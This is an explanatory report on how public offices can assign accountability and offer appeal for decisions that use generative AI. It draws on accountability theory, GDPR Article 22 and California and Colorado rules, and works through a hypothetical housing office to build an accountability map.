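# Accountability and appeal for decisions made with generative AI

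## What it means to answer for a decision that AI helped to make

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. Offices mostly use large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text from everything that came before. These models now contribute to decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a home, a job, a loan or refugee status. A decision counts as AI-assisted when a model summarised, drafted, scored or recommended something that the decision-maker then used. A person or institution still has to answer for the result. The affected person, whom the decision is about, may never have used the system and may not know it exists.

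### What a language model does with a case file

Usually the model summarises a file, drafts the reasons or the letter, or recommends an outcome, and some systems do all three. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two pilot tools, one that condenses the transcripts of asylum interviews and another that finds and summarises policy information about particular countries. The minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, described the interview summariser as an aid to casework that officials cannot use to decide a claim. Even so, a summary shapes what an official has in mind when deciding. According to a legal opinion quoted by EIN, an immigration-law information service, both tools write new text for the decision-maker to consider, whereas an index would only point to passages in the original.

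Older software in public offices mostly applied fixed rules or calculated scores. A rule such as "refuse if the applicant has lived in the district for less than two years" gives the same answer whenever the same facts go in, and anyone can read it. A score, such as a credit rating, is harder to inspect, but it is one number on a known scale, so an office can set a cut-off and count the errors on either side. A language model produces prose that reads much the same whether or not the case file supports it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model returns something even when it lacks the knowledge the question requires.

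An AI summary can leave facts out or make them up. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, according to a Home Office answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces under the title *Asylum*. Among the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. The pilot ended by April 2025 and newer models have lower error rates, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current systems fail, but the same type of failure still occurs. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, includes a participant's account of a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. The participant added that the client might not have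 received the right care plan if the social worker had not read it. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but only someone who knew the original assessment could have caught the error.

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that better models will not eliminate the problem, and cite two mathematical results. One shows that a model whose confidence matches its training data must invent facts at some minimum rate, which depends on how many facts appear only once in that data. The other shows that any such model must make errors on some inputs. The first result concerns facts that a model recalls from training, so it applies less to a summary of a file supplied to the model. The second is more general but gives no error rate.

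Outputs can also differ from one run to the next, because the software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely candidates. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example in which ten answers to one clinical question fall into three meanings, shared by seven, two and one of the answers. They measure the spread as entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers with each meaning. The entropy here is about 0.80, compared with 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 1.10 if the three meanings were equally common. A wide spread is a warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer, but a model that makes the same mistake ten times shows no spread. Behaviour can also change over longer periods, because the supplier, which builds or sells the system, may update the model. The deployer, which uses the system in its own decisions, may also change the instructions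 or the documents that the model draws on.

### An invented housing office

A hypothetical housing office receives 1,000 applications a month. A language model summarises each file and recommends an outcome, a caseworker decides, and a manager signs the letter. The model recommends refusal in 430 cases, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong.

Of the 430 refusals recommended each month, 50 are mistakes, or about 12%. A caseworker who accepted them all would wrongly refuse 600 people a year. The wrong recommendations have the same format and even tone as the right ones. Suppose one of the 50 concerns a woman whose file includes a doctor's letter about her lungs and the damp in her flat, but the summary omits the letter.

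### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability mean different things in her case, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is about who has the task. The caseworker has to consider the file and decide, and the manager has to sign. Accountability is about who must explain the decision and face consequences if the explanation fails. That may be the caseworker, the manager or the head of the service, depending on who is asking. Liability is about who can be made to pay. If a court awards damages, the organisation is more likely to pay than the caseworker.

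Part of the confusion comes from language. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, notes that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" that separates it from "responsibility". Philosophers divide responsibility further. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes causal responsibility (a scientist stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin), moral responsibility (she drops it on purpose) and role responsibility (she had a duty to keep the laboratory safe). Responsibility for a task is closest to role responsibility.

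The distinctions matter because an office can meet one requirement and neglect another. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers on AI equate accountability with transparency, explainability or liability. The housing office could publish the name of its model and settle every claim through its insurer without anyone telling the woman why it refused her.

### An actor and a forum

Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but many writers on AI have since adopted his definition.

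The actor first tells the forum what it did and gives its justification, then the forum questions the account and passes judgment. Scholars disagree about whether the forum must also be able to punish. Bovens holds that the actor must face possible consequences, even if none follow, because otherwise it is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints and often secure redress but in many countries cannot punish anyone. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, as does a forum's power to block or amend a decision.

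Some familiar arrangements do not meet this definition. If the woman telephones and a caseworker reads out the reasons the model drafted, she has received information, but Bovens would not call it accountability if the caseworker has no duty to respond to her questions and a bad answer has no consequences. Openness does not meet the definition either, because it need not involve scrutiny by a particular forum. Nor does a manager's power to give orders, which is a form of control and can exist without any obligation to explain.

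Public bodies answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists courts, professional associations, political forums (such as elected representatives), administrative bodies (such as auditors and ombudsmen), and social groups (such as charities and clients). They ask for different information and apply different standards. A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful, and an auditor might ask what the model saves. The woman herself is a weak forum because she can ask questions but cannot impose consequences. Her position depends on contestability, meaning whether she can in practice challenge the decision before someone who can change it.

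The forum also struggles to identify the actor, because many officials contribute to a decision and outsiders can't easily tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways around it. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, without searching for a culprit. It can start with the person at the top and then assign blame down the hierarchy. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick but rarely fair. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs the most evidence. If a model was used, that evidence has to include what the model produced and what the caseworker did with it.

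The model cannot be the actor. It can generate a justification on request, but nothing a forum does in response will matter to it. The handbook chapter similarly argues that blame has no purpose when its target cannot feel its effects.

### When the machine comes first

A model can still change the accountability relationship without being a party to it. In *Evolving Generative AI*, Elliott, Deepak and MacCarthaigh argue that generative systems split accountability into two phases. The forum once dealt with the human actor from the start, but now it deals with the machine first and the human second. Their example is healthcare triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They worry that this arrangement makes officials secondary and disconnects them from citizens, and they urge public bodies to consider this before deployment. Their argument is conceptual and, by their own description, partly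 speculative.

It applies only partly to the housing office, where the caseworker, rather than the applicant, uses the model. The order of events is still similar. By the time the woman asks a person for an explanation, a draft of it already exists, and the caseworker who defends it may be seeing some of its reasons for the first time.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

An older paper, *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), goes further and argues that nobody can fairly answer for what some machines do. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If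 the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss a costly meeting. The operator gave no bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to be held responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

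*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the premise that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. A driver who knows she has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure has no control of the wheel at that moment, but she is still responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, people who deploy an unpredictable system answer for the kinds of harm they could foresee, even if they could not foresee the particular case. The chapter allows that there may be a gap in responsibility where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It also accepts that responsibility can be reduced. For example, a soldier who fires on false information from a drone seems less responsible than one who relied on his own eyes.

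For office work, the reply is the stronger position. A manager who introduces an AI summariser knows, or ought to know, that some summaries will omit something important. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, a deployed language model changes because a supplier updates it or a deployer alters its set-up, and an investigator can trace both. The problem that usually remains is that several people could each plausibly bear responsibility. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) reaches this conclusion about AI that supports clinical decisions. Better records can reduce this problem of many hands.

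Matthias considered having a human check the machine but dismissed the idea in a footnote, arguing that if an expert were available to supervise every machine, nobody would need the machine. The housing office has a caseworker for every file, but it presumably bought the model so that caseworkers would spend less time reading. If they had to repeat all the reading to check the model, they would save no time.

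### Whether that person did any evaluating

The office can name the person who approved a decision, but it is harder to establish whether that person exercised any judgement. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a recruiter who works from an AI ranking of applicants. The firm trained the system on its old hiring records to predict a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can say who approved what. But she never examined the definition of merit built into the data, and the question of whom to hire, and on what grounds, was settled before it reached her. Walton thinks that holding her responsible in these conditions comes close to scapegoating the nearest human.

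*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) separates three questions: who is to blame for a decision, who can justify it, and whose decision it was. There is a gap in ownership when a tool's built-in values significantly influence the outcome and the person using it has not endorsed them. This is clearest with recommendations, which weigh some considerations above others. Zeiser argues that purely descriptive output can have the same effect, because its designers have already chosen what to measure and how. His argument also fits a case summary. Leaving out the doctor's letter amounts to treating the woman's health as irrelevant, a judgement that no official made.

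Expecting people to own their decisions has limits. Zeiser accepts that everyone relies on other people's judgements, such as when they trust a scientific study, and treats ownership as a matter of degree. In public administration, caseworkers are also not supposed to apply their own values. Legislators and councils set the rules on who gets housing, and an official who substituted personal preferences would be doing the job badly. The useful test for the housing office is therefore whether the caseworker applied the office's criteria to this applicant's evidence, and whether she could have reached a different result and defended it. This is narrower than Walton's or Zeiser's test.

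Walton adds that good performance makes such evaluation less likely. His essay argues this without measurements, but the housing figures illustrate the mechanism. A caseworker who checks the recommended refusals will find 380 of the 430 sound, and each one she confirms gives her more reason to skip the next check. Walton compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle. Engineers had used a component beyond its tested limits, and they came to treat each safe return as proof that the limits did not matter. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the broader tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

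### From scope to redress

An office that wants real evaluation, and wants applicants to be able to test whether it happened, has to arrange for both before it sends the first letter. It first decides which uses of AI need an accountable person and a right of appeal. It then maps who performs each step, who answers for it and to whom. Someone reviews the model's output against the evidence before it takes effect. A named person signs to confirm that the work is correct or properly checked, and answers for that statement. The office keeps a record of what the model produced and what people did with it. It notifies applicants that AI played a part and gives them the reasons for the outcome. Applicants can appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. If the decision was wrong, the office corrects it and puts things right for the person who complained and for others harmed by the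 same fault.

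## Deciding which uses of AI need an accountable person and a right of appeal

An office can't assign responsibility for uses of AI that it doesn't know about, so it first needs an inventory. Purchase records are a poor guide because staff often use general assistants that came with their office software, as the social worker in *Fault Lines* did. Because one product can also do several jobs, the inventory needs a line for each use, stating what goes into the model, what comes out, who reads the output and what that person decides next. The last item matters most, since the same summary may be harmless in a training exercise but decisive in a refusal.

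### Sorting by harm and ease of undoing

For each use, the office then asks how much a wrong output could harm someone and how easily the office could undo the harm. It should judge the potential harm by the worst plausible error. Even a routine letter asking for missing documents could give the wrong deadline and lead the office to close the application.

A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it, someone has the power to reverse it, and what the person lost is still available. The housing office can withdraw a wrongful refusal in a minute, but by the time it does, it may have let the flat to another family. The woman whose doctor's letter was left out of the summary may never find out, so she would have no reason to complain.

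| Use in the housing office | Harm if the output is wrong | Undoing it | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a public leaflet | Slight: confused callers | Easy: correct the leaflet | Ordinary supervision |
| Drafting requests for documents | Moderate: a wrong deadline can close an application | Easy if the applicant complains in time | A named owner and a quick way to reopen applications |
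| Summarising a file for a caseworker | Serious: missing evidence can lead to refusal | Hard: the omission is invisible in the summary | A named owner, review against the file, and appeal |
| Recommending refusal | Serious: loss of a home | Hard once someone else has the home | The same |
| Recommending an end to emergency accommodation | Severe: a family may have nowhere to sleep that night | Very hard | The same, and a delay so that the family can appeal first |

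The right of appeal applies to the decision, not to the model's output. An applicant can appeal a refusal whatever part the model played in it, and the office should not make her prove that the model caused it.

Most people would accept that someone should answer for a refusal recommended by AI. An AI-written summary is more contentious, because an office can call it a reading aid and say that the caseworker made the decision. Lawmakers have set different rules about which uses require accountability.

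### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

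If "solely" is read literally, an organisation can avoid the article by having an employee press a button. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit-rating company involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score that predicted whether the applicant would repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

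The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, since Article 22 would not cover the scoring company, which refused nobody, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

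The SCHUFA ruling applies readily to a recommendation that caseworkers nearly always follow. It is harder to apply to a summary, which contains no score that points to one outcome. A lawyer could argue that a caseworker who reads only the summary draws strongly on it, but the ruling concerned a score from an outside company and does not settle the point.

The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Signing a decision without reading it would not count as meaningful involvement.

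### Technology that replaces human decision-making

California's regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, set a similar threshold. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains this as using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, weigh it with other relevant information and have authority to change the result. Significant decisions include those about housing, lending, education, employment and healthcare.

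The regulations apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy act. A business is covered if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Many organisations therefore fall outside the regulations, regardless of what their software does.

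The European and Californian thresholds share a weakness because both depend on how the human reviewer behaves, which the person affected rarely sees. An applicant who receives a signed letter can't tell whether the caseworker read her file for twenty minutes or approved the draft in ten seconds.

### Output that materially influences a decision

Colorado has taken a broader approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT, that materially influences a consequential decision. Such decisions concern access to housing, jobs, education, credit, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services and public benefits. The definition of material influence has two parts, and an output must meet both:

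1. The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning one of more than trifling weight.
2. The output affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Colorado's AI Act may apply even when a person makes the final decision. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Colorado, unlike California, has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. It adds that an organisation might fall outside the Act if a reviewer examined every output with the underlying material and exercised independent judgement.

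The exclusions matter more for generative AI. The Act excludes a tool that someone uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A second exclusion covers using ADMT to summarise, organise or present information for human review, provided the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Act also excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, and most general-purpose chatbots if their supplier does not intend them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use.

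The scope of the exclusion therefore depends on what counts as an inference. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposed defining an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the system reaches. Under that definition, a summary noting that an applicant "submitted a doctor's letter dated 3 March" contains no inference, but one that calls her medical evidence "limited" does. Language models readily write sentences of the second kind, so an office that wanted to rely on the exclusion would have to check its summaries for them.

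The definition handles omissions less well. If the model leaves out the doctor's letter but otherwise reports the file accurately, its summary contains no opinion about the woman. The summary could decide her case even though the tool only summarises.

### How Colorado replaced its law before using it

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that would have required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it while publicly asking legislators to revisit it, as the National Law Review recounts. Legislators repeatedly failed to agree on changes, and in autumn 2025 Polis convened a working group whose framework they largely adopted. On 14 May 2026 he signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 Act before any of it had taken effect. The new law drops the programmes and assessments and consists mostly of notice requirements and individual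 rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

ZwillGen considers the 2026 Act's threshold somewhat narrower than the 2024 Act's. The 2024 Act covered output that assisted a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, whereas the 2026 Act requires an actual effect. Business groups still found the new threshold too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called it significantly lower than California's and asked Colorado to tighten it through rules.

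The Department of Law published draft rules on 11 August and invited comments on two readings of material influence. Under the stricter reading, an output would count as a material influence unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the looser reading, an output would not count unless it was a substantial factor, and an organisation could argue that independent evidence had played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog on privacy, judged that the looser reading would make it easier for organisations to avoid the Act. The department chose the looser reading in a revised draft of 6 October.

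At the public hearing on 26 October, companies in technology, banking and other industries complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. But the privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, reports that the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and Staney writes that a court order now suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties are still due to begin on 1 January, but a Colorado office can't know when the state will be able to enforce them.

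### Presuming that the output mattered

It is difficult to prove that an output affected someone's mind, so the October draft relies on a presumption. According to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output is about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome is consistent with it. If the model recommends refusing the woman, the caseworker reads the recommendation, and the office refuses her, the state presumes that the model materially influenced the refusal.

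The office can rebut the presumption with evidence, for example that the caseworker independently reviewed substantial information beyond the model's output, or that the refusal followed from a fixed cut-off that the office applies to everyone. Other records made at the time can also help. Under the August version of the looser standard, which the October draft built on, it also mattered whether the decision-maker had the authority to decide and knew enough about the subject to understand the evidence.

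Crenshaw objects that the presumption rests on confusing correlation with causation. It applies automatically to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software. The Chamber argues that this penalises accurate tools and weakens the incentive to conduct human review at all. It asked the state to delete the agreement condition and make independent review and authority the test.

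The housing figures support part of this. An excellent caseworker who studied every file and ignored the model would agree with 380 of its 430 recommended refusals each month, or 88%. A caseworker who accepted every recommendation without reading the file would agree with all 430. The agreement rate barely distinguishes the two caseworkers, and the gap shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

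A presumption decides who must produce evidence, and the objection is weaker against that role. The office knows what the caseworker opened, how long the review took and what notes exist. Applicants know none of this, so almost none of them could prove influence if they had to. Records kept by the office would let an excellent caseworker rebut the presumption, but not an inattentive one. The presumption still places a real burden on the office, which needs usable evidence for hundreds of sound refusals to expose a much smaller number of careless ones.

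The adopted rules may have dropped the agreement condition. In the passages that Staney quotes, the presumption applies once the system has produced a score or recommendation about a person and the organisation has reviewed it before or during the decision. In one example, a hiring manager interviews the candidates, examines their work and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the interviews and work samples can probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence. Another factor in the adopted text is whether the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review.

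### Whether summaries change decisions

Colorado's exclusion for summaries assumes that they influence people less than recommendations do. The evidence on this is thin and mixed.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real care records for 617 people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. He had language models summarise both versions and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Since the records in each pair differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

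Google's Gemma showed the largest differences between men and women. Its summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while its summaries of women's records more often played down their needs. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Both models date from 2024, so the results can't be used to estimate the bias in current models. But they show that two models of the same generation can treat the same records differently, and that an office can test for this by swapping details in its own files.

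Rickman measured the wording of the summaries and did not ask social workers to make decisions from them, so the experiment does not show whether understated needs lead to less care. He reasonably infers that they could, because care depends on assessed need.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues took that further step in a different setting, in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). They gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The summaries had made the reviews sound more positive. This is direct evidence that a summary can change a choice without recommending anything. But the sample was small, and the participants were only choosing products such as headlamps and radios. They also had no training and no duty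 to check the source, so a caseworker with the file open may be harder to sway.

An earlier experiment suggests that the form of an AI's output affects how much it influences people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read descriptions of mental-health emergencies and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Without AI advice, participants' choices showed no bias. When a biased model recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, participants' choices remained unbiased.

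That result supports treating recommendations more strictly than descriptions, but Colorado's Act divides uses differently. The Act covers classifications, such as a flag for violence, even though the flags in this experiment did not change decisions. It may not cover a slanted summary, although the summaries in the shopping experiment changed many choices.

None of these experiments tested housing officers or benefit officials on real files. Before relying on summaries, the housing office could run its own test by having some caseworkers decide a few hundred closed cases from the full file and others decide them with the AI summary. It would need two groups working from the full file alone to measure how much caseworkers disagree anyway. Only a larger difference between the full-file and summary groups would suggest that the summary affected decisions.

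### The housing office under each threshold

Whether a use of AI needs an accountable person and a right of appeal depends on what the office does with the model and which law applies. In the table, we assume that each law covers the organisation.

| How the office works | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only summarises, and the caseworker decides from the summary | Probably outside, though SCHUFA leaves room for argument | Arguable, since the caseworker weighs no other information | Outside if the summary contains no inference that influences the result |
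| The model recommends, and the caseworker studies the file and decides independently | Outside | Outside | Presumed inside, but the office can rebut this with evidence |
| The model recommends, and the caseworker nearly always accepts without reading the file | Probably inside, by the reasoning in SCHUFA | Inside | Inside |

The laws also differ in which organisations they cover. California's act governs for-profit businesses, so its regulations would not cover a council's housing office but could cover a large private landlord. Colorado's act has no size threshold and includes non-profit organisations, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. It lists public benefits, but it binds a "person doing business in Colorado", and a public agency would need legal advice on whether that phrase includes it.

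The housing office asks its model for a recommendation in every case, so the first row does not describe it. If its caseworkers read the files properly, only Colorado's law would apply, and the office might rebut the presumption. If they do not, the office is likely to be covered under all three thresholds. The office may not know which row applies, and the answer may differ between caseworkers.

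The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* includes an example of an organisation that gives grants to home buyers. The organisation uses a system to determine eligibility, and an employee reviews the result. The system finds that an applicant's income is above the limit, and the organisation denies the grant. Under the draft, the organisation must explain the system's part in the denial even though an employee reviewed the result.

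Whether a draft letter counts also depends on timing. If a caseworker has already refused an application and asks the model to put the recorded reasons into plain English, the model has only helped communicate the decision. If the model drafts a refusal before the caseworker has decided, the draft contains a recommendation, whatever the office calls it. The inventory should therefore record when staff see each output.

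Switching off the recommendations would probably take the office outside Colorado's Act, but the summary would still leave out the doctor's letter. The office should therefore set its own threshold below the legal ones and count a decision as AI-assisted whenever the caseworker used the summary. Every refusal among the 1,000 monthly applications would then have a decision owner and a right of appeal, but these requirements would not apply to the leaflet.

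## Drawing the accountability map

The housing office knows from its inventory which uses of AI need someone to answer for them. It now has to decide who that is and record it in an accountability map, a document that names who does each step of an AI-assisted decision, who answers for that step, and to whom. If the office waits until a refusal goes wrong, everyone involved will have a reason to name someone else.

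Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*, a newsletter article, recommends a one-page map for each system, with one person's name in each cell, never a committee. It reserves the full map for systems that deal with customers or make real decisions, to spare harmless uses the paperwork. The principle is sensible, but the article puts tools that summarise documents in its lowest tier because it assumes that a person edits the text before it is sent out. That would be a mistake in the housing office, where a caseworker who reads only the summary can't restore a doctor's letter that was left out, because she doesn't know it exists.

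### The procedure

1. List every step in order, from the arrival of an application to the end of an appeal. Ask the people who do the work, since the manual may be out of date. Include decisions that come before any file arrives, such as which version of the model to use and what instructions to give it.
2. Mark where the model's output enters, and every later step that relies on it. The manager who signs a refusal may never open the summary, but her letter will repeat its omissions.
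3. Name one decision owner for each step, meaning the person who answers for the outcome and has the power to change it. One person may own several steps. If two people seem to own the same step, split it until each part has a single owner.
4. State what the owner can do without asking anyone. "Oversees the model" is too vague to check, whereas "can switch the model off" is easy to test.
5. State what evidence the owner must see before the step is complete.
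6. Name the person or body that can question the owner and impose consequences.
7. Name a deputy who has the same powers and the same access to files.
8. List the events that trigger a revision, and set a review date in case none of them occurs.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, guidance for Australian government bodies, suggests questions about powers and evidence, including whether the decision-maker can override or disregard the AI's output, what she needs to know about its limits, and what record she will keep of her reasoning wherever the decision calls for judgement. The agency also wants public bodies to consider how they will review and test any later change in the system's use.

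### The housing office's completed map

The last row of the office's map covers the incident register, a running list of AI failures and near misses. Its owner can start a look-back review, a search through past decisions for other people harmed by the same fault. The override rate in the fourth row is the share of the model's outputs that staff change or reject.

| Step | The model's part | Decision owner | Can do without permission | Must see | Answers to | Deputy |
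|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | None | Intake supervisor | Hold an incomplete application open | The scanned file and a list of what the applicant sent | Casework manager | Senior intake clerk |
| Model's configuration | Produces all later outputs | Digital manager | Restore an earlier version or switch the model off | Test results on closed cases after every change | Head of housing | Systems analyst |
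| Summary | Writes it | Caseworker on the file | Reject it and work from the file | The file itself | Casework manager | Duty caseworker |
| Recommendation | Makes it | Casework manager | Suspend recommendations for any type of case | A monthly sample checked against files, and the override rate | Head of housing | Deputy casework manager |
| Decision | Caseworker has seen its output | Caseworker on the file | Decide against the recommendation | The file and the office's criteria | Casework manager | Duty caseworker |
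| Letter | Drafts the wording | Casework manager, who signs | Withhold the letter and return the case | The caseworker's reasons and the documents behind them | Head of housing | Deputy casework manager |
| Appeal | None | Appeals officer | Reverse the decision | The file, the model's output, the caseworker's notes and anything the applicant adds | Head of legal services | Appeals officer from another department |
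| Incident register | Its failures are among the entries | Risk manager | Have the model paused and start a look-back review | Complaints, appeal results and staff reports | Audit committee | Complaints manager |

The table gives job titles, but the office's own copy would add names and telephone numbers. Several caseworkers share the work, so the map needs a rule for identifying one person for each application, which here is that the caseworker on the file owns the decision.

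A caseworker answers for the decision to refuse one applicant, while the digital manager answers for settings that affect all 1,000 applications in a month. The map should name both, so that the manager has to fix a fault that recurs in every summary and the caseworker has to explain to the woman why the office refused her.

The appeals officer answers to the head of legal services, so she can reverse a refusal without overruling her own boss. The audit committee appears in the "answers to" column. A committee causes no problem there because it acts as a forum in Bovens's sense and does not own a step.

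The office prints the date and the model's version at the top of the map. It revises the map whenever the supplier updates the model, the digital manager changes the instructions, an owner leaves, staff find a new use for the system, or a failure occurs that no row covers. Otherwise it reviews the map every six months.

### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many organisations already have a simpler document, a RACI chart, which lists tasks down the side and people across the top. A letter in a cell shows that person's role in the task. The responsible person (R) does the task, the accountable person (A) answers for it, anyone consulted (C) gives advice beforehand, and anyone informed (I) hears about it afterwards. By convention, each task has exactly one A. For the refusal letter, the clerk who prepares it would be R, the casework manager who signs it would be A, the office's lawyer would be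 C, and the applicant would be I.

A RACI chart is useful for exposing badly divided work. If a row has no A, nobody is accountable for that task, and if it has two, the task is likely to lead to a dispute. A column full of A's suggests an overloaded manager.

But the A does not show whether the casework manager has the authority to withhold a letter, or whether she sees the file or only the draft. If caseworkers followed every recommendation, she would sign 430 refusals a month, or more than 20 each working day, and the chart does not show whether she would have two minutes for each or twenty. It represents the applicant worst, because none of its role codes stands for someone who can challenge the result.

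The housing office's map has columns for authority and evidence and a separate row for the appeal, but it still has no column for time.

### Role-level accountability contracts

An office can also turn a row of the map into an agreement with the person it names. *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a contract that sets out what each person or organisation must do at each stage of a system's life. Each is then accountable for the outcome within their own role. CSIRO expects such contracts to remind developers of their ethical duties and give staff clearer expectations.

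It also warns that the contracts can become complex and that staff may feel confined to their prescribed duties. That confinement would be a problem in the housing office, where an intake clerk who notices that a summary omits a doctor's letter should speak up even though someone else is responsible for summaries.

CSIRO's four examples of existing contracts are a government data-sharing template and three companies' product terms of use. They cover dealings between organisations or with customers, so they are weak evidence that such contracts work between an office and its own staff.

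A contract for caseworkers might require them to open the file before refusing anyone. A fair contract would also commit the office to giving them enough time and never penalising them for disagreeing with the model. If it bound only the caseworkers, it would make them easier to blame without making wrong refusals less likely.

### What official frameworks ask for

The best-known American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls on organisations to document roles and lines of communication, have executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and define who oversees a system. NIST is now revising the framework.

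NIST's accompanying playbook is more practical. It recommends separating the management of development from the management of testing, so that people do not test their own work. It also suggests recording who will receive concerns about a system and whether they have authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. In *Map*, NIST also asks who maintains, re-checks and updates the system after deployment. An organisation that answered these questions would have much of what it needs for the configuration and incident rows.

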